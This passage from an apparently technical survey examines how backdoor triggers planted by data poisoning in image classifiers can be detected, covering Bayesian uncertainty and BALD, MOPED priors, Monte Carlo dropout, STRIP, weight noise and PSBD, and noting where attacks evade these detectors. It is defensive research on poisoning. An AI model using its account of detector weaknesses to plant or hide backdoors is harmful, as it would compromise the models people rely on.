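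Müller and Hein did not test backdoors, where normalization could help or hurt. If a trigger shortens the feature vectors, the normalized distance might detect it when the ordinary distance does not. But if a trigger changes only the length of the vectors, normalization removes all evidence of it.

A better density model also cannot make up for unsuitable features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) identifies two ways feature-based detectors fail. The network may give familiar and unfamiliar images the same features, or the features that distinguish them may be lost among many irrelevant ones. When the researchers used knowledge of the unfamiliar images to select the most useful features, the plain Mahalanobis distance outperformed two more elaborate methods, but a defender who does not know the trigger cannot select features this way.

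A backdoored network that labels triggered cats as dogs must represent them differently from ordinary cats. However, its training does not require it to represent triggered cats differently from real dogs, and a detector that compares images with the target class, here dogs, depends on that difference.

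## The case for Bayesian uncertainty: plausible models should disagree about triggered images

A detector based on Bayesian uncertainty measures how strongly the training data constrain the network's prediction for an image, without comparing the image's features with those of any class. Ordinary training produces one set of weights, but many other sets would fit the training images about as well. The prediction is well constrained if nearly all of these sets give the image the same label. Otherwise, it depends partly on which set training happened to produce. The case for the method is that these sets of weights should disagree about triggered images.

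### A distribution over weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. The starting point is a prior, $p(w)$, which assigns a plausibility to each setting $w$ of all the weights before any data come in. The likelihood, $p(D \mid w)$, is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the labels in the training set $D$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

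$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(D \mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}$$

To classify a new image $x$, the network averages its predictions over the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, compare this to using an infinite number of networks, each weighted by its posterior probability. They explain that nobody can calculate it exactly because a network has too many weights and its formula is not suited to exact integration. The 20-layer network that Subedar and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 has about 270,000 weights, and trying just two values for each would mean $2^{270{,}000}$ networks.

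Hamiltonian Monte Carlo closely approximates the posterior by moving through weight space and visiting settings in proportion to their probability. It is very slow, and even for small networks, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues needed several hours on eight graphics processors in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). Most practical work therefore uses cruder approximations.

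### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(w)$ and adjusts $q$ until it is as close to the posterior as its form allows. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log q(w) - \log p(w \mid D)$ over draws from $q$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The posterior is unknown, but substituting Bayes' rule gives

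$$\mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)] = \mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D \mid w)] + \log p(D).$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, so training can ignore it and minimize the other two:

$$\mathcal{F}(q) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)]}_{\text{complexity cost}} \; \underbrace{-\;\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D \mid w)]}_{\text{likelihood cost}}$$

The names of the two costs come from Blundell and colleagues. The likelihood cost is the ordinary training loss, summed over the images and averaged over draws of the weights. It is high if many draws misclassify training images. The complexity cost grows as $q$ moves away from the prior, which keeps the distributions from shrinking to single values. Many researchers describe the same procedure as maximizing $-\mathcal{F}$, the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

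The likelihood term grows with the number of images, while the complexity term enters only once. A weight that affects the loss on thousands of images therefore gets a narrow distribution. If a weight affects the loss on none of them, only the complexity term remains, and the best distribution for that weight is the prior.

In the mean-field version, each weight has its own Gaussian with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, independent of all the others. This doubles the number of values to learn. Each training step works as follows:

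1. Draw a random number $\epsilon_j$ from a standard Gaussian for each weight.
2. Set the weight to $w_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\epsilon_j$, where $\sigma_j = \log(1+e^{\rho_j})$. This keeps $\sigma_j$ positive for any value of $\rho_j$.
3. Run a batch of images through the network with these weights and compute the two costs.
4. Adjust every $\mu_j$ and $\rho_j$ slightly to reduce the total.

All images in a batch normally share one draw of the weights, because separate draws would take too much memory and time. An unlucky draw then affects the whole batch, and averaging over the images does not remove the error. Flipout, a sampling method from Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Flipout*, avoids this at about twice the computing cost. It draws one matrix of deviations from the mean weights, $\widehat{\Delta W}$, for the batch and then changes the signs of its entries differently for each image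 $n$:

$$\Delta W_n = \widehat{\Delta W} \circ r_n s_n^\top$$

Here $r_n$ and $s_n$ are random lists of $+1$ and $-1$, and $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. Since the Gaussian deviations are independent and symmetric around zero, flipping their signs doesn't change their distribution. Each image therefore gets its own valid draw, and the errors largely average out. In all the architectures Wen and colleagues examined, the variance of the gradient was inversely proportional to the batch size, as it would be with fully independent draws.

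### Priors from an ordinarily trained network

Valdenegro-Toro (2026) warns in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that training a large Bayesian network can fail completely, even with Flipout. Krishnan, Subedar and Tickoo (2019) proposed a remedy called MOPED in *Specifying Weight Priors in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Empirical Bayes*. They first train an ordinary network of the same architecture, then centre the prior for each weight on its trained value, with a variance of 1. They also start $\mu_j$ at that value and, for complex networks, set the initial $\sigma_j$ to a fixed fraction of the weight's size. Training then proceeds with the usual two-part objective.

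| Task | Ordinary network | Mean-field, random start | Mean-field with MOPED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human activities in video | 85.1% | 2.9% | 86.7% |
| City sounds | 81.7% | 14.3% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 56 layers | 92.6% | 89.6% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 layers | 91.1% | 87.8% | 91.6% |
| MNIST | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

The figures are classification accuracies. The two largest networks, which have over 140 million parameters each, were usable classifiers only with MOPED. MOPED raised accuracy by three to four percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by almost nothing on MNIST.

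A prior is supposed to be chosen before seeing the data, so taking it from the training set is controversial. Blundell and colleagues tried adjusting the prior during training and got worse results, because the prior quickly adapted to the poor weights found early in training. MOPED avoids this problem by setting the prior once, after the ordinary network has finished training.

Backdoor detection raises a different problem, because Subedar and colleagues took their MOPED weights from a network trained on the full poisoned set. The prior and the starting distribution are therefore both centred on weights that already contain the backdoor. The prior probably has little effect, since a variance of 1 is wide for a network weight. The starting point may matter more, because the likelihood term of the loss also includes the poisoned images and so does not push the weights away from the backdoor.

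### From draws to a suspicion score

After training, the detector draws $T$ sets of weights and runs the image through the network once with each. Subedar and colleagues used 40 draws. If $p_{t,c}$ is the probability that draw $t$ gives to class $c$, the averaged prediction is

$$\bar p_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{t,c}.$$

The predictive entropy measures how evenly the averaged prediction is spread over the $K$ classes:

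$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} \bar p_c \log \bar p_c$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and $\log K$ when all classes are equally likely. BALD subtracts the average entropy of the individual draws:

$$\mathrm{BALD} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

The formula comes from *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011). BALD stands for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. In active learning, a program chooses which examples a person should label next. Houlsby and colleagues wanted the examples whose labels would be most informative about the model's parameters, as measured by the mutual information between the label and the parameters. Computing this directly would require a new posterior for every candidate example and every possible label.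 But because mutual information is symmetric, it can be computed from the predictions alone.

For two classes, a prediction of (0.99, 0.01) has an entropy of $-0.99\ln 0.99 - 0.01\ln 0.01 \approx 0.056$ nats, and a prediction of (0.5, 0.5) has an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats.

| Predictions of the draws | Averaged prediction | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of the draws | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
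| Half (0.99, 0.01), half (0.01, 0.99) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.64 |
| All (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| All (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

When the draws confidently contradict each other, BALD is close to its two-class maximum of 0.693. When every draw is undecided, the averaged prediction and predictive entropy are the same as when the draws disagree, but BALD is 0. A smudged digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 could produce this result, because every plausible network would give the two digits about equal probability. BALD is high only if the predictive entropy is high and the average entropy of the individual draws is low (*BatchBALD*, 2019).

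BALD is also 0 when all draws agree confidently, whether they are right or wrong. If every draw has the backdoor, a triggered image scores the same as an easy clean one.

A few draws that disagree with the rest are enough to raise the score. If 36 of 40 draws give the attacker's label with 99% confidence and the other four give the true label with the same confidence, BALD is about 0.29. If only one draw disagrees, it is about 0.09. But the sample can easily miss rare disagreement. If 1% of the posterior ignores the trigger, there is a 67% chance ($0.99^{40}$) that none of the 40 draws ignores it.

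### Why a rare trigger should divide the draws

Most weights in a classifier affect its output on thousands of training images, but the weights that link the trigger to the attacker's label are constrained only by the poisoned images, which may be few. The posterior over these weights should therefore be wide.

A linear model makes the effect easy to calculate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact posterior for linear regression with Gaussian noise. Suppose the trigger is one pixel with brightness 1 in $m$ poisoned images and 0 in all others, and the other weights are known. Their formula then reduces to a posterior variance for the trigger weight of

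$$\frac{1}{m/\sigma^2 + 1/\lambda},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\lambda$ the prior variance. If both are 1, the standard deviation of the weight is 1 without poison, 0.41 with 5 poisoned images, 0.14 with 50 and 0.045 with 500.

With very little poison, some draws link the trigger strongly to "dog" and others only weakly. For an image of a cat with the trigger, the first kind of draw predicts "dog" and the second predicts "cat", since the cat is still fully visible. Both can be confident, and BALD detects this kind of confident disagreement. Such a conflict is plausible because in the traffic-sign experiments of Tang and colleagues, the classifier often predicted the real sign despite the trigger.

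This argument does not require the features of triggered cats to differ from those of real dogs in any single network, so it avoids the main weakness of feature likelihood. The defender can also compute the score without a clean reference set, but may need one to choose a threshold.

Some evidence from unfamiliar images supports this idea. Krishnan and colleagues trained a 56-layer Bayesian network on CIFAR-10, then tested it on images of house numbers and on photographs from another collection. Its uncertainty was higher on both than on CIFAR-10 test images. As with the bordered video clips, though, the network had never seen such images in training.

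### Poisoned images also shape the posterior

A posterior is conditioned on all the training data, including the poisoned part. Two settings of the weights could fit the clean images equally well, where one has the backdoor and gives each poisoned image its false label with 99% probability, and the other ignores the trigger and gives that label 1% probability. Each poisoned image would multiply the likelihood ratio between them by 99, so 50 images, the number that was enough for Yang and colleagues' patch, would favour the backdoored setting by a factor of about $10^{100}$.

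The comparison leaves out how many settings there are of each kind. In a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, settings without the backdoor could outnumber those with it by an enormous factor. But that factor does not grow with the amount of poison, while the likelihood ratio grows exponentially, so with enough poisoned images practically every draw has the backdoor.

The draws can also predict the same label while their weights still differ widely. Trigger weights of 8 in one draw and 20 in another may both push the target class's probability close to 100%. BALD compares predictions, so it is near zero even though the weight is still poorly determined.

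More poison therefore makes the attack more reliable and the uncertainty signal weaker. If half of the draws ignore the trigger, BALD is high, but the averaged prediction could go either way and the attack often fails. If nearly all of the draws follow the trigger, the attack works and BALD is close to zero. The detector is most useful when most draws follow the trigger but a noticeable minority does not.

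In *Backdoor Attacks on Bayesian Neural Networks using Reverse Distribution*, Pan and Mishra (2022) claim that Bayesian networks naturally resist data poisoning because random weights disturb the response to the trigger and regularization limits the effect of small input changes. Random weights alone do not establish this, because the likelihood term in training favors weight distributions whose samples reproduce the false labels despite the randomness. Subedar and colleagues found that their Bayesian networks did learn the backdoor, considered this unsurprising, and concluded that the networks would have to train on clean held-out images to detect the attack.

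### What changes with clean training data

If the Bayesian network trains only on clean images, the posterior contains no information about the trigger. In a fully connected network, every pixel has its own weight to each first-layer neuron. Izmailov and colleagues proved that if a pixel is black in every training image and the prior treats its weight as independent of the others, the posterior for that weight is identical to the prior. Each draw from the posterior therefore gives the pixel a random weight. When a trigger lights up the pixel, it affects each draw differently, and the predictions can diverge.

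An ordinary network behaves differently because its training usually includes a penalty on large weights. If a pixel is black in every training image, nothing counteracts the penalty on its weight, so the weight shrinks to about zero and the network ignores the pixel. A Bayesian network trained on clean images can therefore react to a corner trigger that an ordinary clean network would overlook. The proof extends to any direction in pixel space along which the training images do not vary. Adding noise in low-variance directions of MNIST lowered the Bayesian network's accuracy but barely affected the ordinary network's.

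Izmailov and colleagues regard this sensitivity as a defect. A Bayesian network was more than five percentage points more accurate than an ordinary one on normal CIFAR-10 test images, but on heavily pixelated images its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network. Reacting to unusual inputs is useful in a detector, but a detector built on such a network would also react to harmless noise.

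The theorem may also give little help against a small trigger. If $k$ normally black pixels light up fully, the input to each first-layer neuron changes by a random amount with standard deviation $\alpha\sqrt{k}$, where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the prior. This is $2\alpha$ for the four-pixel trigger that Subedar and colleagues used on MNIST, compared with $20\alpha$ for noise that fully lights 400 black pixels. The smaller change may be too weak to alter the label in any draw. If so, every draw still classifies the digit correctly and BALD stays low.

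Convolutional networks, the usual choice for photographs, apply the same small filters everywhere in the image, so no weight is tied to a particular corner. For these networks, the theorem covers only patterns that break a regularity common to all small patches of the training images. A plain white square probably does not break any such regularity, because ordinary photographs also contain flat bright areas and straight edges.

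These results describe the accurate posterior that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo approximates. Izmailov and colleagues note that mean-field inference and dropout are more robust to such changes in the input, so a detector that uses them may get a weaker signal. MOPED could weaken it further because it sets each initial $\sigma_j$ in proportion to the weight's size. If ordinary training has driven a weight to about zero, its $\sigma_j$ also starts at about zero, and only the complexity cost can increase it.

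Clean training also requires enough trusted images to train a whole classifier. A defender with that many could use the resulting classifier, which has no backdoor. The defender could also find many poisoned images without measuring uncertainty, by checking for labels that disagree with the classifier's predictions, such as a 7 labelled 0.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a common training technique that sets randomly chosen neurons to zero at each step so that the network does not rely too much on any one of them. It is normally switched off after training, but *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on. In Monte Carlo dropout, the network processes the same image $T$ times, with a new random set of neurons zeroed each time. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their variation is an estimate of model uncertainty. BALD can then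 be computed with the same formula as before, using each pass in place of a draw from the posterior.

Dropping a neuron is equivalent to setting its outgoing weights to zero, so each pass effectively samples the weights from a distribution. Gal and Ghahramani showed that dropout training with a penalty on large weights approximately minimizes a variational objective for a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts a distribution directly over functions. The method works with any network that already uses dropout and adds no parameters. In their test on atmospheric carbon dioxide records, the estimated uncertainty grew as the network extrapolated beyond its data.

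Later tests of dropout were less favourable. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted curves to 15, 50 or 150 points with a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network with sampled weights were both less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the uncertainty from dropout was about the same everywhere. Combining several dropout networks that had started from different random weights gave the uncertainty a more appropriate shape, but this requires training each network separately.

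Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved part of this for networks with one hidden layer in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*. If dropout is not applied to the input pixels, the variance of the output at any point on a straight line between two images cannot exceed the larger of the variances at its ends. Suppose the ends are a clean cat and the same cat with a full-strength trigger, and the output variance is low for both. The cat with a half-strength trigger lies midway between them. Plausible networks could easily disagree about whether the cat or the trigger determines its class, but the variance under dropout must be low there too.

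Like dropout, mean-field Gaussians have a similar limit, along certain lines in input space. Networks with two or more hidden layers can in principle represent the missing uncertainty with either method, but in the experiments of Foong and colleagues, variational training of deeper networks could still fail to find it.

Dropout also doesn't directly measure how much evidence supports a weight. Osband and colleagues proved that copying every training example any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, whereas a true posterior would become narrower. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) adds that the distribution always consists of separate points, whatever the shape of the true posterior, and depends on an arbitrary probability of keeping each neuron. In practice, however, the variation can fall with more data, as it did for a two-class problem in comparisons that Valdenegro-Toro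 describes, though it stayed about the same for a curve-fitting problem.

Dropout silences a neuron equally often whether 50 or 5,000 images determined its weights, so a backdoor trigger's rarity does not by itself make predictions uncertain. The uncertainty depends instead on how many neurons carry the response to the trigger. If only one does, silencing it can restore the true label, but if fifty do, losing a few makes little difference. Predictions for triggered images can then be very stable even though the network learned the trigger from few examples.

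## The opposite case: triggered images give unusually stable predictions

A trigger is easy for a network to learn because it looks much the same in every poisoned image and, in the simplest attacks, always comes with the same label. Dogs, by contrast, differ in pose, colour and background. For most of the attacks that Li, Koren and colleagues tried, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. A network that has learned the trigger this well should keep giving the attacker's label even when the image or the weights are disturbed enough to change its predictions for ordinary images. Unusually low uncertainty would therefore suggest that an image is poisoned.

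The Bayesian argument suggests the opposite rule, flagging the images with the most uncertain predictions. A detector that flags high uncertainty when it should flag low uncertainty, or the reverse, accepts the triggered images and flags clean ones.

### STRIP: blending an image with other images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, proposed an early detector of this kind, which later studies still use as a baseline. It screens images at run time and needs only the network's output probabilities and a small set of clean images. For each incoming image, it works as follows:

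1. Draw $N$ clean images at random. Gao and colleagues usually used 100.
2. Blend each of them with the incoming image, so that both pictures show through.
3. Run the blends through the network and compute the entropy of each prediction.
4. Average the entropies and flag the incoming image if the average is below a threshold.

With $y_{n,i}$ as the probability of class $i$ for blend $n$ and $M$ classes, the score is

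$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n, \qquad H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}.$$

To illustrate the idea, Gao and colleagues put a nine-pixel square on 600 MNIST training images and labelled them all 7. They then blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and another 7, and the network's prediction changed from blend to blend. When they added the square to the 8 and repeated the blending, the network predicted 7 every time. The square remains in each blend and triggers the backdoor on any digit, so blending in a second digit makes little difference.

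Gao and colleagues describe the signal as the randomness of the predicted classes, but their formula averages the entropies of the separate predictions, like the term that BALD subtracts. If the network labels one blend 5 and another 3, each with 99% confidence, the average entropy is only about 0.08 bits even though the predictions contradict each other. STRIP therefore works best when blending a clean image makes the individual predictions uncertain. Clean MNIST digits averaged only 0.196 bits, out of a possible 3.32. CIFAR-10 photographs averaged about 1 bit, which leaves more room for a threshold below them.

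A defender can set the threshold without any triggered images. Gao and colleagues measured the entropy of clean images, assumed it was normally distributed, and set the threshold so that 1% of clean images should fall below it. For the square trigger on MNIST, the threshold was 0.026 bits and STRIP missed 1.85% of triggered digits. On CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs, it missed none. For one CIFAR-10 trigger, the lowest entropy among 2,000 clean images was 0.029 bits, and the highest among 2,000 triggered images was less than a hundred-millionth of a bit. Ten blends were enough on traffic signs and took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

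STRIP also detected a nearly invisible version of that trigger, at 90% transparency. It missed 0.1% of those images with a threshold set to flag 0.5% of clean ones. The margin was narrower for a semi-transparent Hello Kitty cartoon that covered the whole picture. STRIP still separated the two groups, since the lowest clean entropy was 0.0035 bits and the highest triggered entropy was 0.0024. They could have overlapped in a slightly different sample.

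STRIP works less well against a trigger that affects only certain classes. Gao and colleagues trained a network to classify triggered images from seven CIFAR-10 classes as horses. It did so for 98.2% of those images, but for only 19.7% of triggered ships and 12.4% of triggered trucks. Because the trigger's effect depends on the object in the picture, blending in another object can interfere with it. The entropies of clean and triggered images still had different distributions, but Gao and colleagues concluded that a defender without triggered examples probably could not use the difference. The next-class rule raises the same problem.

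An attacker who controls training can also retrain the network until blended clean and triggered images have nearly the same entropies, as *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) showed.

Independent tests found STRIP much weaker on triggers other than patches. *NCCR* (Pu, Song and Wang, 2025) reported its F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate and has a maximum of 1. On CIFAR-10, STRIP scored 0.99 for BadNets patches, but only 0.74 for a pattern blended into the picture and 0.65 for a faint wave pattern.

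### Adding noise to the weights

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, disturbed the network instead of the image. They tested four backdoors:

- **MNIST.** They put a 4×4 white square on 6,000 of the 60,000 training images and labelled them 1. The network had four layers.
- **Traffic signs.** An eight-layer network had a backdoor that responded to a 5×5 white square.
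- **Faces, square.** VGG-16, a much larger network, recognised 83 celebrities and had a backdoor for a square trigger.
- **Faces, watermark.** The task and architecture were the same, but the trigger was a pattern spread across the whole image.

They made 100 copies of each network, adding Gaussian noise to the weights of the fully connected layers, and counted how many copies changed each image's label. With a little noise, most adversarial images changed label in many of the copies, while clean and triggered images mostly kept theirs. With more noise, most clean images changed label too, but triggered images still tended to keep theirs.

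Jin and colleagues explain the order by distance from the decision boundary, where the network switches from one label to another. An attacker makes an adversarial change as small as possible for one image, so the image ends up just across the boundary. A trigger has to move every image across the boundary, so it moves many of them far past it.

The noisy copies resemble draws from a Bayesian network with an independent Gaussian for each weight. However, Jin and colleagues chose the amount of noise, while Bayesian training learns each weight's spread from the data. Their result shows that triggered predictions stay stable under a chosen amount of weight noise, but not how strongly the training data determine those predictions.

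They also adapted three detectors of adversarial images that use deep features. Kernel density estimation measures how close an image lies to $m$ reference images of its predicted class in the last hidden layer:

$$K = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{-d_j^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $d_j$ is the distance between the image's activations and those of reference image $j$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a reference image's influence fades with distance. A low value marks the image as suspicious. This is a form of feature likelihood that does not assume Gaussian classes or require a covariance matrix.

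Local intrinsic dimensionality compares the distances $r_1,\dots,r_k$ to the $k$ nearest reference images of the predicted class:

$$L = \frac{k}{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_k)}$$

An image inside a cluster has some neighbours much closer than others. If the four nearest are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the value is about 1.7. An image outside the cluster is about equally far from all its neighbours. Distances of 10, 11, 12 and 13 give a value of about 7.9, which is high and marks the image as suspicious.

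The remaining detector tracks how an image's class assignment changes across the layers. At each layer, it assigns the image to the class of its five nearest reference images. Clean images usually keep the same class from layer to layer, while triggered images resemble their original class in the early layers and the target class in the deeper ones. The detector's score is the sum of $\log p_i$ for every layer $i$ where the class switches and $\log(1-p_i)$ for every layer where it does not, where $p_i$ is the share of clean images that switch at layer $i$. If only 2% of clean images switch at some layer, a switch there lowers the score by 3.9, while staying in the same class lowers it by 0.02.

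The table gives the AUROC for triggered images, in per cent.

| Backdoor | Weight noise | Class switching across layers | Kernel density | Local intrinsic dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.66 | 99.89 | 99.99 | 96.70 |
| Traffic signs | 81.81 | 96.28 | 99.25 | 99.25 |
| Faces, square | 96.54 | 94.92 | 99.64 | 87.65 |
| Faces, watermark | 80.81 | 95.72 | 70.85 | 75.88 |

Kernel density beat weight noise on three of the four backdoors, which supports the case for feature likelihood. It compared triggered digits, which the network had classified as 1s, with real 1s and separated the two groups almost completely. But it did badly on the watermark, where weight noise scored ten points higher. Jin and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the pattern's spread across the picture. Class switching was the most consistent method, scoring at least 94.9% on every backdoor.

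These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Jin and colleagues chose the noise level, the width $\sigma$ and the number of neighbours by experiment for each task. A defender without triggered images would have less to guide these choices. Weight noise was the slowest method, taking 230 milliseconds per image on MNIST, compared with 2.7 for kernel density and 1.5 for an ordinary prediction.

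Replacing the noise with dropout worked on the larger networks but failed on MNIST, where triggered digits changed label about as readily as clean ones. According to Jin and colleagues, only a few neurons carried the backdoor in the small network, so dropout often disabled it. In VGG-16, the many remaining neurons preserved the response to the trigger. The stability of a triggered prediction under dropout therefore depends on the network as well as the trigger.

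### How an image can have unusual features and a certain label

A triggered image can have unusual features and still get a stable prediction. Its feature likelihood depends on how far it is from other members of its class, while the stability of its label depends on how far it is from the decision boundary.

Suppose a network classifies images as "cat" or "dog" using a single score $z$, and the probability of "dog" is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Images of real dogs have an average score of 4 with a standard deviation of 1. In a cat image with the trigger, the cat contributes −4 and the trigger contributes 16, for a total of 12.

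The network gives an average dog, which scores 4, a 98.2% probability of being a dog. It gives the triggered cat, which scores 12, a probability of 99.9994%. The cat's score is eight standard deviations above the average for dogs, so a density fitted to real dogs would easily flag it. Now suppose that noise in the weights lowers both scores by 5. The dog drops to −1 and the network labels it a cat. The triggered cat drops to 7 and is still labeled a dog with 99.9% probability, because the high score that makes it atypical also keeps it far from the decision boundary.

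An image can also be atypical in ways that hardly affect the score. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the feature directions that are best for detecting unfamiliar images are nearly useless for telling classes apart. A triggered image of a cat may therefore keep traces of the cat that a density model can detect but that have little effect on the classifier.

A weaker trigger makes the prediction unstable. If it adds only 5, the triggered cat has a score of 1. The network still classifies it as a dog, with 73% probability, but even slight noise can restore the true label. The score is again unusual for a dog, this time because it is too low. Images with unusual features can therefore have either very stable or very unstable predictions, depending on how far the trigger moves them past the decision boundary.

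### From dropout uncertainty to prediction shift

*PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses stability under dropout to filter training sets. It assumes that the defender has the poisoned data, controls training and has a small set of clean validation images, which need no labels.

They first tried ordinary Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with different neurons switched off. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a poison rate of 10% and measured the standard deviation of its confidence in the predicted class. They expected poisoned images to have the lowest uncertainty, followed by clean training images and then clean images not used in training.

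For BadNets, predictions were much less uncertain on poisoned images than on clean ones. For WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole picture, predictions on poisoned images were sometimes as uncertain as those on clean images or more uncertain. For Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to make poisoned and clean features hard to separate, predictions were slightly more uncertain on poisoned images than on clean training images. Both WaNet and Adaptive-Blend include correctly labelled cover images, which may make the trigger a less decisive cue. For WaNet, tripling the pixel values before applying dropout further narrowed the gap in uncertainty between poisoned and clean training images instead of widening it.

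Li, Chen and colleagues then counted how often dropout changed the predicted class, an event they call a prediction shift. For a set of images $D$ and $k$ passes with dropout, the shift ratio is

$$s(D) = \frac{1}{k|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\hat y(x;\theta)\neq \hat y(x;\theta_i')\right],$$

where $\hat y(x;\theta)$ is the class that the full network predicts and $\hat y(x;\theta_i')$ is the class it predicts in pass $i$ with some neurons silenced. They used three passes. They trained the network for these tests without dropout and switched dropout on only afterwards, so the argument that dropout approximates a Bayesian model, which concerns networks trained with it, does not apply. The method is better understood as a test of how the network behaves when damaged.

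In a network trained on clean data, the predicted class changed about equally often for images with and without the trigger as the dropout rate rose. About 60% of the clean training images that changed class were reclassified as "cat". In the networks with BadNets and WaNet backdoors, at a certain dropout rate, the class changed in about 80% of predictions for clean images and in almost none for poisoned ones. Nearly all the clean images that changed class were reclassified as "airplane", the attacker's target class.

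### The neuron-bias explanation

Li, Chen and colleagues attribute the shift to what they call neuron bias. During training, some paths through the network become strongly tied to particular classes, and the trigger creates an especially strong path to the target class. A clean image of a frog has enough frog features to outweigh this tendency. Heavy dropout removes many of those features, and the network falls back on the target class. A poisoned frog image already has the target label, so falling back on that class does not change its prediction.

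As evidence, they compared the final feature maps of a clean image with those of its triggered version. The maps were clearly different in the full network but almost identical under dropout. This fits the explanation, but heavy dropout could also make the features of any two images more alike. Comparing clean images of different classes would help distinguish a general loss of information from a specific shift towards the target class.

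The class that clean images shifted to also varied. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, most clean images shifted to some class other than the target, although poisoned images still shifted less than clean ones. The stability of poisoned images under dropout is therefore the more general finding, since clean images shift towards the attacker's class only in some settings.

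If this explanation is right, a detector of this kind may have particular trouble with clean images of the target class. Dropout that pushes nearly all predictions towards "airplane" should leave predictions for real airplanes unchanged, so they would look as stable as those for poisoned images. Airplanes make up about a tenth of the clean images in CIFAR-10, and the finished method wrongly flagged 10.4% of clean images in the BadNets test, though the match could be a coincidence.

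### How PSBD scores an image

Many clean images keep their label under dropout but lose much of their confidence. PSBD, short for Prediction Shift Backdoor Detection, therefore scores the change in confidence instead of counting changes of label. If $c$ is the class that the full network predicts, the prediction shift uncertainty is

$$\mathrm{PSU}(x) = P_c(x;\theta) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}P_c(x;p,\theta_i'),$$

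where $P_c$ is the probability of class $c$ and $p$ is the dropout rate. A low value is suspicious.

Suppose the full network classifies a clean image of a frog correctly with 98% confidence, and three passes with dropout give "frog" 9%, 10% and 11%. For a poisoned image, the full network's confidence is 99%, and three passes with dropout give 97%, 98% and 99%.

| Image | Full network | Average with dropout | PSU | Standard deviation across passes |
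|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Poisoned | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The standard deviation cannot distinguish these images, because the three passes agree in both cases. PSU can, because it compares the passes with the full network. BALD computed from the dropout passes would also fail to distinguish them, because it too measures disagreement among the passes. This may be one reason PSBD succeeds on WaNet when plain dropout uncertainty fails.

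The dropout rate has to be high enough to change predictions on clean images but low enough that the trigger still works. The defender does not know which training images are poisoned, so PSBD compares the whole training set with the clean validation set. It selects a rate at which about 80% of validation predictions shift and the difference between the two sets' shift ratios is largest. If 10% of the training images are poisoned and their predictions never shift, while the rest behave like validation images, the training set's shift ratio will be 72%, and the eight-point gap shows that the set contains a stable group.

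The gap shrinks in proportion to the poison rate. It would be only 0.08 points at a rate of 0.1%, which was enough for a patch to create a backdoor in the experiments of Yang, Miller and Kesidis. Ordinary differences between training and validation images could easily hide a gap that small. The score might still work at that poison rate, but the gap would give the defender little help in choosing the dropout rate.

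PSBD sets its threshold at the 25th percentile of the validation images' scores. If the threshold is 0.60, PSBD flags the poisoned image in the example and keeps the frog image.

On CIFAR-10, it flagged an average of 13.6% of the clean training images, not the quarter one might expect. This is probably because the network has already fitted these images and starts with high confidence in their labels, so its confidence has further to fall. Difficult clean images can be wrongly flagged because their starting confidence is low. If the network begins with only 35% confidence, the score cannot exceed 0.35, and the image will look suspicious however unstable its prediction is.

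### How PSBD compares with other detectors

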